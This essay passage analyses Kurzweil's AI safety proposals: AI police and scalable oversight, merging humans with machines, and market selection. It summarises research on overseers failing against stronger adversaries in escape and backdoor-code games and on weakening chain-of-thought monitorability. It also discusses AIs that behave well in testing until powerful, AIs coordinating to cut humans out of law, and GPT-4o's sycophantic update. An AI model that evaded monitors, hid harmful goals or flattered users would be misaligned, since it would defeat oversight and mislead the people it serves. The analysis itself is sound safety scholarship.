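A machine gets around a barrier because the barrier keeps it from achieving its goals. It would have no reason to use its intelligence against the goals themselves, even though a lesser intelligence designed them. Hibbard's objection is sound on this point, and it shows that Kurzweil had argued only against barriers. Designing a machine's goals is also a technical strategy, so Kurzweil's argument did not justify ruling out every technical strategy.

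The designers may give the machine goals that differ slightly from the ones they intended, and it would then have no reason to accept correction. At that point the argument about barriers applies again. Yudkowsky, who also rejected containment, had made the design of goals his main subject, while Hibbard's review only refers readers to a longer treatment elsewhere.

Hibbard accepted that some people would build machines whose values did not comply with regulation. He wanted society to develop complying AIs that could "help detect and eliminate non-complying AIs." He pointed out that this was very close to Kurzweil's program for defending against viruses and nanobots. Kurzweil had admitted that those defenses would be very difficult to build but insisted on them anyway, and Hibbard thought the same logic applied to AI.

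This is the defense-first answer to hostile AI that Kurzweil's book lacks. His objection, as worded, doesn't apply to it, because a defense run by complying AIs would not be the product of a lesser intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested something similar in the 1960s, in a passage that Vinge quoted. Good thought the first machine to surpass people would be the last invention they needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

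AI police must meet the same conditions as any immune system, such as recognizing an attacker in time. They must also be as capable as the AIs they pursue. If Vinge was right that safety rules make a machine less able, AIs that follow those rules will tend to be weaker than the ones they pursue. Someone also has to make sure that the police AIs follow the rules. If people cannot do this directly, they will need other AIs to help them, and those AIs will probably be weaker than the ones they inspect.

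### How well weaker overseers do

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured it by having language models play games in which an adversary tries to escape control and an overseer tries to prevent it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. Each model received separate ratings as overseer and adversary in each game, since a game may be easier for one side. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

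From these ratings they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an adversary 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as a group of five, which player is the hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful feature that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
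| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The Debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. The other results would be alarming for any defense that has to work every time. Engels and his coauthors estimate that success generally falls further as the gap widens.

Some of their other results are less favorable to Kurzweil's argument. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better overseers but hardly better adversaries. In Backdoor Code, adversaries gained more from general ability, but mainly because more of their altered programs worked. When a program worked, a more capable model was no better at getting it past the overseer. Even the strongest adversaries had trouble beating the weakest overseers much more than half the time. In these games, greater intelligence helped less with deception than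 Kurzweil's premise suggests, and the design of the contest mattered a great deal.

The games were simple, and the researchers had instructed models to act as the adversaries. The hidden features in Backdoor Code were often obvious to a human reader. None of the models came close to superintelligence, so applying the results to a superintelligent AI means extending a trend well beyond the data.

Engels and colleagues also studied whether a chain of overseers works better than a single overseer. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Each step is easier because the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply.

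Their formula shows when a chain of overseers helps. If the game favors neither side, adding steps lowers the chance of success. Suppose the final adversary is 400 points above the first overseer. A single step succeeds about 9 percent of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24 percent of the time, and both succeed only 6 percent of the time. With four steps, the chance is below 2 percent.

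If the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage and the gap in general ability is 800 points, a single step again succeeds about 9 percent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time, and all four succeed about 33 percent of the time. Using more than four steps lowers the chance of success. So Hibbard's police could vouch for one another only in a contest that already favored the overseer, and even then the chain in this example fails two times out of three. The figures in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

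A weak overseer may also fail for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a test of nine language models as monitors, on a task with a calculable best possible score. Where the warning sign was plainest, the models averaged 61 percent, 39 points below that score. More capable models did no better, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest effect. Yet a 20-line program achieved the best possible score, and the models came within a fraction of a percent of it once the researchers told them what to compare.

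The monitors were intelligent enough for the job but did not know what to look for. A very simple check may therefore be enough for defenders who understand the threat. This helps less against a superintelligent machine, because defenders would have to know in advance which sign to check for, and Kurzweil's argument starts from attacks they fail to foresee.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in its products. Some developers do use related techniques called AI control, which are designed to limit the harm a model can do even if it is working against its overseers. Researchers have outlined how a company could argue that such controls make a possibly hostile model safe to release, but nobody has yet made that argument for a real system.

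Developers also commonly have one AI model watch another's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

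## Merging humans with machines

Kurzweil's main alternative to barriers and monitors, which keep people separate from the machine, was to merge the two. He expected strong AI to be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" and concluded that it "will reflect our values because it will be us."

Merging with machines would answer his argument against barriers, that a lesser intelligence cannot contain a greater one. People who added machine intelligence to their own would no longer be the lesser intelligence, and they could foresee attacks that an unaided person would miss. They would also have fewer adversaries, because a machine that is part of a person has no separate interests.

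However, a company could still build an AI that had no connection to anyone's brain. That AI could be an adversary, and merged people would have to match its abilities. For merger to work as a defense, it has to happen before anyone builds a hostile AI, and the merged mind has to keep the person's original values.

### From implants to nanobots

Kurzweil thought the merger had already begun by 2005, when people were using cochlear implants to hear and other implants to control Parkinson's disease. He did not expect surgery to take it much further, because a surgeon can place an implant in only one or a few parts of the brain. He predicted that nanobots would take over from surgical implants around 2030. Billions of them would travel through the bloodstream to the brain's capillaries, where they would stay and communicate wirelessly with nearby neurons. As evidence that this could work, he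 cited "neuron transistors" from the Max Planck Institute, which could detect a neuron firing, make it fire or stop it from firing, all without touching it.

The nanobots would start by adding fast connections to the hundred trillion or so slow ones in a human brain. They would also link the brain to separate machine intelligence and to other people's brains. Kurzweil expected the machine part of people's thinking to predominate by the end of the 2030s and to be billions of times more capable than the biological part in the 2040s. He thought copying a whole brain into a computer would become possible around the late 2030s, but expected most people to change gradually instead. He expected a "postbiological era" to follow eventually but gave no date for it.

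In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking proposed that people keep up with computers by improving human intelligence through genetic engineering and by connecting brains directly to machines. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, called the genetic proposal unrealistic because machines would pass the human level before the first engineered generation grew up. Gene therapy for adults would be quicker, he argued, but their brains would still be made of the same slow material. He wrote that electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the brain's electrochemical ones, and that nobody can download knowledge into a neuron.

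Kurzweil agreed with Hawking about connecting brains to computers, but he wrote that even with nanobots, people would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades," until around the middle of the century. He cited Moravec's observation that a hybrid brain would end up 99.999…% nonbiological, which would make the biological part "pretty trivial."

### The biological share of a merged mind

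Kurzweil's own figures show how trivial. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He also predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. If a person adds one $1,000 computer to their brain, the biological share of the combined mind is:

biological share = brain capacity ÷ (brain capacity + machine capacity)

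The brain's share of the total computation is one eleventh, or about 9 percent, in the early 2030s and about one ten-billionth in the mid-2040s. A smaller machine would make little difference, since even a dollar's worth of computing would leave the brain with only a ten-millionth of the total.

A small part of a mind can still direct a much larger part. The hypothalamus, an almond-sized region of the brain, makes people hungry and thirsty, and the rest of the brain works out how to get food and water. But these regions evolved together, whereas engineers would have to design the machine part of a merged mind to serve the biological part. If they knew how to do that, they could probably make a separate AI serve people too, and nobody would need to merge for safety. Otherwise, merging would only move the unsolved problem inside a person's head.

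Merger might make one part of the engineering easier, because a machine connected to a person's brain could observe their reactions directly and might learn what they want more accurately than one that has only their words. Engineers would still have to get the machine to act on what it learned.

The biological part would also have trouble supervising a machine part so much faster than itself. Kurzweil has since put human neural processing at several hundred cycles per second and digital technology at several billion, or about ten million times faster. While the biological part spent one second considering a proposal, the machine part would have the equivalent of almost four months to think. Vinge's prisoner has the same advantage over its slow masters, but here both would be parts of the same mind.

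Kurzweil considered the whole mind human because it would grow out of a human one, and he did not claim that the biological part would stay in charge. On this view, what matters is whether the person's values survive the growth. Going from equal shares to a ratio of ten billion to one takes about 33 doublings. If each doubling carried a 2 percent chance of changing the person's values in a way they would have rejected beforehand, the chance of getting through all 33 without such a change would be about 51 percent (0.98³³). The 2 percent is invented, and the true figure could be far lower. People could also check themselves after each doubling and undo a bad change, but they would be judging it with their changed values and might approve of the result.

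Kurzweil wrote of the postbiological era only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential." That is much weaker than saying AI will share human values because it will be human, and he acknowledged that the strategy was not foolproof.

Kurzweil had even less to offer people who did not want to merge, because the argument that AI "will be us" did not cover them. He thought the new intelligences would seem to them like "devoted servants," although looking after them would take only a trivial part of those intelligences' power. In one of the book's invented conversations, Molly asks what will happen if she wants to remain as she is, and George, a machine from 2048, promises to be devoted to her anyway. Later in the conversation, Kurzweil's character expects the machines to have great respect for their biological heritage, but he does not explain what would make that respect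 last. Molly complains that she would be a pet, and Ned Ludd remarks that Kaczynski had predicted the same. Nobody in the conversation contradicts them.

### Whether a merged person is still human

Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, "or even human," and he thought such robots would in no sense be humanity's children. When he raised these worries with Danny Hillis, a computer designer he greatly respected, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis may well have been right about how people would feel, but people can also get used to a loss, and a gradual loss is harder to notice.

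Kurzweil argued that nobody could say where humanity would end. He asked whether a person with one neurological implant is still human, then one with two, ten nanobots in the brain, or 500 million. He saw no sense in drawing the line at 650 million. To him, being human meant belonging to a civilization that tries to extend its limits, and a merged person would still belong to it. But the lack of an exact line does not rule out that enough changes could make a person no longer human, just as a man can go bald even though no single hair makes the difference.

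He was less certain whether an individual would survive the process. If someone scanned his brain while he slept and built a copy, he reasoned, the copy would not be him, because he would still be in bed. If surgeons instead replaced his brain a little at a time, he would seem to survive every operation, but the result would be a mind identical to the copy, with no original left. He concluded that gradual replacement "means the end of me," and then noticed that the body already replaces its own atoms in much the same way. He still held that a person is a pattern that persists over time, but did not claim to have solved the puzzle.

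For safety, a merged person's values matter more than their identity. Kurzweil could survive the merger as himself and still be very dangerous if he had stopped caring about other people, while a successor who was not really him would be no danger to anyone if it cared about the same things he did. Joy's objection therefore mainly casts doubt on whether merger is desirable, and only indirectly on whether it would protect people.

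### Whose values the machines would reflect

Hibbard accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be "us" and asked, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to merge first, and everyone else later if the first group allowed it. He pointed out that the same reasoning would justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since people build and control those too. He feared that people would keep all their competitive instincts while differences in intelligence between them grew larger than the present difference between people and their pets. The more intelligent would then show the others about as much respect as people now show their pets.

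Kurzweil answered worries about inequality by arguing that information technologies start out expensive but soon become almost free. Mobile phones fit this pattern, since they spread from the rich to most of the world within a few decades. But he also expected the machine part of people's minds to at least double in power every year. With yearly doubling, a person who could afford only five-year-old technology would have a thirty-second of the power of someone with the newest, and a person with ten-year-old technology would have about a thousandth. Falling prices would keep improving poorer people's technology without narrowing the gap in power.

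In proposing defenses against viruses and nanobots, Kurzweil assumed that some people would deliberately try to kill everyone else. If those people merged with AI, it would reflect their values too. He recognized this in general terms, writing that the changes he foresaw would also "amplify the ability to act on our destructive inclinations." Joy had found a similar warning in Moravec, who described how dangerous a human could be "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot." Other merged people might be able to stop such a person if they were at least as capable and noticed in time.

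Enhancement might drive even someone with good intentions insane. Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that the parts of the brain evolved to work together within narrow limits. A change in the balance of a few brain chemicals can trigger schizophrenia, so he thought that moving the brain far from its natural design would be more dangerous still. An enhanced person who went wrong might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky granted that a kind person already has all the moral complexity that programmers would need to give an AI. But engineers can design an AI with wide safety margins, which natural selection never gave the brain.

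The link between brain and machine would be another weakness. Kurzweil wanted nanobots to provide virtual reality by blocking the signals from people's senses and replacing them with artificial ones. The nanobots could also stop a person's limbs from moving and produce emotions. A hacker or a hostile AI could use all of these abilities. Kurzweil warned that the stakes of software security would be "immeasurably greater" once people had software running in their brains, and he expected that governments would sometimes need to monitor it. In another of the book's conversations, his character says that anyone who has a bad experience in virtual reality can leave. Molly points out that this assumes they still control the software, and he concedes that this is a concern.

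This makes merger a risky defense against an AI that people do not already trust. Merger connects the AI to their brains, while a barrier at least keeps it away from them. People would need to know that the AI was safe before they joined it, and merger gives them no way to find out.

### Building a 747 or enlarging a bird

Yudkowsky's main objection was that merger would come too late. He made the case for an extreme version of it, in which scientists scan a person's brain into a computer neuron by neuron and then make the copy more intelligent. He argued that by the time they could do this, someone would almost certainly have built an AI already:

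- The computer would have to reproduce every biological detail that affects thought, which takes far more computing power than the brain itself has. AI developers would therefore already have more than enough power.
- Scientists would probably need advanced nanotechnology to make the scan, and the same nanotechnology could produce much more powerful computers.
- Researchers would have been using less complete scans for years to learn how the brain works.
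- To improve the copy, they would have to understand in detail how the parts of the brain produce intelligence.

Anyone who had all this could build an intelligent machine without the brain. Yudkowsky compared the choice to choosing between building a 747 from scratch and enlarging a bird to the same size. Both are hard, but enlarging the bird is harder because it requires the same knowledge of aerodynamics and the bird also has to survive.

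Kurzweil's plan was less extreme because he wanted to add nanobots to a living brain, which would not require copying the whole brain and simulating every biological detail. But it still required advanced nanotechnology and a detailed understanding of the brain. He also expected engineers to reach strong AI by learning how the brain works and building machines on the same principles. If he was right, the knowledge that made merger possible would also make strong AI possible.

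AI developers needed less of this knowledge than either man expected. They built today's systems mainly by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data, without first working out how the brain thinks. But extending a human mind still requires knowing how to connect a machine to it usefully, so AI has gained a longer lead over merger than Yudkowsky's argument required.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans arrived in time to build a Friendly AI, and that he might change jobs if he found an easier and safer route than AI. He argued that waiting for enhancement would be a much worse mistake than working on Friendly AI unnecessarily, because people would have no protection if AI came first but would lose little by having worked on Friendly AI if enhancement came first.

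Kurzweil's own schedule has this problem, because strong AI would arrive slightly before people could merge with it and several years before most of their thinking took place in machines. He expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, nanobots to begin extending people's minds around 2030, and the machine part of those minds to predominate by the end of the 2030s.

### Brain implants in 2026

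Kurzweil restated the plan in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), with much the same dates. In the 2030s, he wrote, people would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. AI would then be "an extension of ourselves" and no longer a competitor. The nonbiological part of the mind would by then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 many millions of times, so the biological share would be at most about a tenth of one percent in the 2030s and a millionth in 2045. His 2005 figures imply a larger share for the early 2030s and a smaller one for the mid-2040s, but in both sets the biological part ends up far too small to outweigh the rest.

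He also made a shorter-term prediction that, during the coming decade, simple connections between brains and computers would affect daily life much as smartphones do today.

Some companies now aim to merge humans with machines. The best known is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance reports that Musk thinks humans and machines will become one. Vance's story is about Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who uses it to move a cursor with his mind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has cofounded Merge Labs, which has a similar long-term aim.

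Neuralink's progress so far is medical. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had worked with more than 30 participants by late November 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration had just allowed it to begin what it called the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. Regulators rely mainly on evidence from a pivotal trial to decide whether a company may sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes them (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Neuralink has not announced the trial's size or length. Yudkowsky had feared that regulators would not allow human experiments. They have allowed these, but brain surgery is easier to justify for a paralyzed person than for a healthy one who wants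 to be more intelligent.

Thirty people is about one in every 270 million. Kurzweil would reply that exponential growth always looks negligible at first. He liked to point out that after a year of work on the human genome, scientists had transcribed only a ten-thousandth of it, yet they finished within the planned fifteen years. By the same reasoning, going from 30 implant users to a billion takes about 25 doublings, so if the number doubled every year, it would reach a billion around 2051. It could grow faster, but implants are harder to spread than software because every new user needs an operation.

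The present design would also be hard to scale up within a single brain. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that the implant reads the brain through threads of wire pushed into the cortex, and that every thread displaces some tissue. Billions of such connections would leave little room for the brain. In November 2026 Neuralink received a patent on a different approach. Surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex, and the neurons would grow into the brain. Electrodes or a camera would read their activity, and light would send signals back. This is closer to what Kurzweil had in mind, since it would add living connections and carry information both ways. For now it is a patented design, and the people in Neuralink's trials use the wires.

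Implants are also slow for the purpose of merging humans with machines. People with paralysis have used experimental implants to control cursors and robotic arms and to produce speech. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes them communicating at home "at speeds approaching natural conversation." This is a great benefit to someone who cannot speak. But a conversation carries only about 25 bits per second in each direction, since people talk at about 150 words a minute and each English word carries roughly ten bits. Kurzweil estimated that the body's signals about touch, temperature and the like bring the brain a few hundred million bits per second, around ten million times as much as a conversation does.

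An implant that worked as fast as speech would let its user direct an AI about as well as anyone with a microphone can, but it would not help them follow the AI's reasoning. Kurzweil sees smartphones and other everyday devices as steps toward merger, and in that loose sense much of humanity has begun to merge with machines. But people who use AI through such devices are still giving instructions to a separate machine and depend on it to carry them out as intended.

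AI's progress has not depended on connecting it to human brains. By 2024, Kurzweil could list systems that had mastered the game of Go, passed bar exams and turned ordinary language into computer code, and he noted that technology was already producing some results that people could not understand. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Kurzweil's 2024 timetable leaves the same gap as his earlier one. He expected that by 2029 AI would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse by text as convincingly as a person. He said a machine able to do this would be far more capable than the best humans in most fields. But he did not expect people to connect their brains to the cloud until the 2030s. In the years between, people would live alongside more capable machines without having merged with them, and would need some other protection.

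## Relying on open markets to select safe AI

In 2005, Kurzweil argued that technology was most likely to embody widely shared human values if it advanced in small steps within a free-market system in which "each step is subject to market acceptance." He had called the argument subtle, but he made it in a single sentence. It did not depend on humans merging with AI, so markets might protect people in the years before a merger.

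In an open market, companies offer many versions of a product, customers buy the ones that serve them well, and companies improve what sells and drop the rest. After many rounds of this selection, the AI systems still in use should suit the people who pay for them, even if nobody has defined human values or inspected a machine's goals.

A simple model shows what such a process can do. Let *r* be the ratio of untrustworthy AI systems to trustworthy ones, and let *w* be how fast the untrustworthy ones multiply compared with the trustworthy ones in each product generation. After *n* generations:

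rₙ = r₀ × wⁿ

The market amplifies customers' judgment, including their mistakes. If customers avoid untrustworthy systems often enough to keep *w* at 0.9, the ratio falls to about an eighth of its starting value in 20 generations. If customers cannot tell the difference, *w* is 1 and the ratio stays the same. If they find untrustworthy systems slightly more appealing and *w* is 1.1, the ratio grows almost sevenfold over the same period.

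### Open markets and secret programs

Kurzweil compared the open market with secret government programs to control AI. He thought underground development would inevitably accompany such programs, and that the two together would create an unstable environment in which dangerous applications would probably dominate. He also thought decentralized systems were more robust than centralized ones. The Internet, for example, routes information around parts that fail. He expected strong AI, too, to emerge from many separate efforts.

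Hibbard replied that Kurzweil could not believe this about every dangerous technology. He wrote that an open market in nuclear weapons would surely not have been better than the secretive government programs that controlled them. The example exposes a gap in Kurzweil's argument, because market acceptance protects only the customer. A dictator who buys a bomb may be satisfied with it, and an AI that helps its owner at everyone else's expense would also sell well.

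Hibbard's other example was Kurzweil's own article with Joy in *The New York Times* of October 17, 2005, which argued against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard concluded that Kurzweil and Joy preferred secret government programs for viruses, and he considered AI more dangerous than viruses.

Kurzweil's position may have been consistent, since withholding one genome is fine-grained relinquishment, which he had always accepted, and leaves the rest of virology open. But withholding it implies that some designs are too dangerous for everyone to have. A finished AI system might be one of them, since anyone who obtains the files can copy it. Kurzweil did not say how to recognize such a system or who should withhold it.

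Kurzweil also left out the option Hibbard wanted, public regulation that democracies agree on and try to extend to other countries. He accepted safety regulation in general, but the only government control of strong AI he discussed was secret control.

### What market selection requires

Kurzweil did not spell out the conditions his process needs, but there are at least four:

- AI has to improve gradually, so that people can try each version before a much more capable one arrives.
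- Customers have to notice harmful goals, or at least the behavior that results from them.
- Failures have to be small enough that people can withdraw the product and repair the damage.
- People have to keep their buying power, or companies will have no reason to please them.

Cars meet these conditions fairly well. When a model has bad brakes, accidents reveal the fault, the manufacturer recalls the cars, and drivers can buy from someone else. Strong AI may not meet them, even by Kurzweil's account. He expected AI that reached the human level to "necessarily soar past" it, and he accepted Yudkowsky's point that nobody can recall a self-improving AI.

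Customers may also be unable to notice harmful goals. In a 2011 paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong warned that many AIs could appear benevolent during safety testing, while they are weak, and cause great harm once they are powerful. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and better defenses, so an AI with harmful goals has a reason to behave well until it has gained both. Until then, it would seem as helpful to customers as a trustworthy AI.

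Customers may not pay to avoid a flaw even when it is well known. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, who support decentralization, write in the Foresight Institute paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s. They add that a security mechanism is very unlikely to spread if it costs even 3 percent more than an insecure alternative. New companies can neglect security because attackers prefer bigger targets. By the time a company is big enough to be a target, it has built everything on insecure foundations and can afford to manage the problem without fixing it.

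Kurzweil took his favorite example of a successful defense, antivirus software, from this same industry. The software market produced repairs quickly but was bad at producing systems that didn't need them.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release covered sycophancy, and it released the update.

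The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, and later said that the users' approval had persuaded it to release the model and that this had been a mistake.

In this small-scale example of market acceptance, users favored the worse product. A user rating a single answer judges whether it was pleasant or useful at that moment. The harm from a chatbot that agrees with everything may appear only after weeks of conversation, and some of it falls on other people, such as a relative the user is angry with.

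The episode also supports Kurzweil in one respect. Users noticed the flattery within days and posted examples, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. But the fault was obvious and the change was reversible. A model that flattered users slightly less might have kept its good ratings without provoking complaints.

Customers can also resist the withdrawal of a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, many users who were attached to GPT-4o protested, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. The restored model was not the April version, and people had many reasons to like it. But if customers became attached to a dangerous model, market pressure would work against removing it.

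### Hanson's case for law and property

The economist Robin Hanson defended a version of the market approach that does not require customers to judge a machine's goals. He thought people should worry less about what AIs want and more about whether people and AIs live under the same law. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this approach in late 2008.

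He did not expect future AIs to let a few old-fashioned humans collect most of the world's income, because nobody would enforce such a system. But he thought AIs would probably enforce more limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Humans who produced nothing would then receive a tiny fraction of all income, which would be "plenty for survival among such vast wealth."

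If humans' share of the economy fell to one millionth while the economy grew a billionfold, their total income would be a thousand times what the whole world earns today. Hanson has described a future economy that doubles within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow a billionfold in 30 doublings, or a little over two years.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. While robots are roughly as capable as people, he argued, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, like good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people are like retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property.

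He developed the comparison in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that humans could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful AI that was merely neutral about their existence. Hanson answered that trade, contracts, law and treaties already let people live at peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs. He thought that modest savings today and secure property rights later could support many descendants. He also advised people to live among robots and share institutions with them, so that alliances would include members of both groups.

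Shared institutions matter most when AIs have something to gain from theft. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a writer who had doubted Hanson's view and came partly around to it, begins with the temptation. At first glance, a powerful AI would take a person's property whenever:

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the person would produce with it

When AIs do everything better and more cheaply, the right-hand side is close to zero, so people are safe only if AIs would lose a lot by stealing from them. Hanson's law increases that loss. If AIs depend on the same courts and property rules as humans, an AI that robs a human threatens every other owner, so those owners have a reason to punish it.

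Yudkowsky thought AIs would find a way around this. He agreed with Hanson that selfish AIs could cooperate with one another, which worried him. He argued that AIs that could read their advisers' source code and monitor all their investments at once would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems." They could adopt a rule that protects every AI's property and no human's without feeling any less secure themselves.

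There are precedents in North America and Australia, where European settlers had secure property rights among themselves while their governments took land from the people already living there. Hanson's advice to intermingle with AIs is sensible, because a rule against human owners is harder to apply when humans and AIs hold shares in the same companies. But it would only be a precaution, since the AIs could still change the law whenever they agreed to.

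Competition might also displace human owners without any theft. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that in an economy run by machines, human shareholders would be parasites, and that paying profits to them would probably be unstable under competition. Suppose two firms each earn a 10 percent return every year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a tenth of its profits to human shareholders and so grows by 9 percent a year. After a century the first firm is about two and a half times as large as the second, but the second has still grown more than 5,000-fold, and so have its dividends. The humans own a shrinking share of the wealth without becoming poorer, as Hanson predicted, unless the larger firm uses its size to take over the smaller one or outbid people for things they need.

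A further objection is that Hanson was answering a claim nobody had made. He was right that neighbors need not have the same tastes. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* points out that two people who each value their own pleasure share a value in one sense, but neither does anything for the other. Those who want AI to share human values mean that it should want humans to have what humans value. In principle, such an AI would be far better than a trading partner. An advantage of Hanson's proposal is that nobody needs to know how to give a machine that goal, but it does require machines that respect the law or fear those who enforce it.

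### What competition does to values

Hanson's argument does not support Kurzweil's claim that markets would lead AI to embody human values. Hanson expected beliefs and values to keep changing as new kinds of minds competed, and he did not find this alarming. For example, he thought an "em," a human mind run as software from a brain scan, might be only mildly upset at dying if recent copies of it lived on. Yudkowsky asked him what good he expected to find in a future where almost nobody valued that good for its own sake.

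Bostrom explored how badly competition could turn out in *The Future of Human Evolution*, an essay from about the same time as Kurzweil's book. In one scenario, digital minds replace parts of their own thinking with more efficient standard modules until there is plenty of intelligent activity but nobody left to experience it. In another, minds that enjoy play, humor and art lose out to minds that only work, because enjoyment takes time and earns nothing.

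These scenarios don't require anyone to break a law or reject a product. The market rewards each replacement because it pays for itself. Markets reflect human values as long as humans are the main customers. If AIs do most of the buying, the market will still select among products, but it will favor whatever helps an AI compete.

Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a global policy to change what competition rewards. That would require what he called a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could be a world government or an AI. This is close to the opposite of Kurzweil's recommendation, and it is also dangerous, because people would have no higher or rival authority to appeal to if the singleton were bad.

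### Many AIs in check

Peterson and her coauthors start from that danger. They argue that civilization as a whole is already a superintelligence, because it solves far more problems than any one person can. It has no single goal, but voluntary exchange pushes it in a helpful direction, since people normally agree to a deal only if they expect to benefit. They therefore propose strengthening this system and adding AIs to it instead of designing a perfect ruler, which would require philosophers to settle what humans really want before the technology arrives.

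Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers set the branches of government against one another mainly to prevent tyranny. They expect AIs with different owners and purposes to keep each other in check in the same way. They quote Sam Altman, who made a similar argument in OpenAI's early days. He said that most people are good and can together contain a Dr. Evil, and he thought many AIs could likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He considered this far more likely than a single AI becoming a billion times more powerful than everything else.

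Checks and balances work only among rough equals. Peterson and her coauthors agree with Bostrom that AI is more likely to take off suddenly than slowly, in which case one system could overpower the rest before any balance forms. They reply that anyone able to give the first such AI good goals should also be able to stop it from seizing control, and ought then to distribute the technology widely. "Do not take over" may well be an easier goal to specify than "do what is best for humanity," but someone still has to build it into the AI reliably, and the market does not do that. Their plan also needs secure computers, which they acknowledge the market has not paid for.

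### One project, most projects or all of them

How well a market could protect people depends on how many AI projects have to go right. Yudkowsky sorted strategies by this number in his 2006 chapter:

| Strategy | Who has to succeed | The situation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One project | The first AI past some threshold can destroy humanity if it is hostile, but can protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly |
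| Majoritarian | Most projects | No early AI can cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can contain the hostile ones |
| Unanimous | Every project | A single hostile AI can destroy humanity, and no Friendly AI can stop people from building one |

Market selection is a majoritarian strategy. At best it makes untrustworthy systems rare, and in the simple model above their share shrinks without reaching zero. That is good enough if a few bad AIs can do only limited damage, as a few criminals can in a city. Yudkowsky thought laws could help in such a world, for example by making researchers publish their safety strategies and penalizing those whose AIs cause harm. But he insisted that people cannot choose to live in that world, any more than they can choose the speed of light, because whether one defector can cause a global catastrophe depends on what AI can do.

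He thought the local case was the most likely and called it a first-mover effect, meaning that the outcome for everyone depends mainly on whichever mind first reaches a key threshold of intelligence. One such threshold is the point at which an AI's self-improvements lead to enough further improvements to keep the process going. He cited humans as a precedent. Chimpanzees are only slightly behind humans in evolutionary terms, but humans crossed the thresholds for speech and technology a little earlier and ended up with all the technology.

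Under a first-mover effect, the outcome depends on the first system, which has to be safe from the start. Customers could reject many bad chatbots and still have no influence over that system, because a company might never sell it. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate how likely this was. He argued for preparing for it anyway, because people who have done so can switch to a majoritarian strategy if AI grows slowly, whereas a plan that depends on slow growth fails catastrophically if AI grows quickly.

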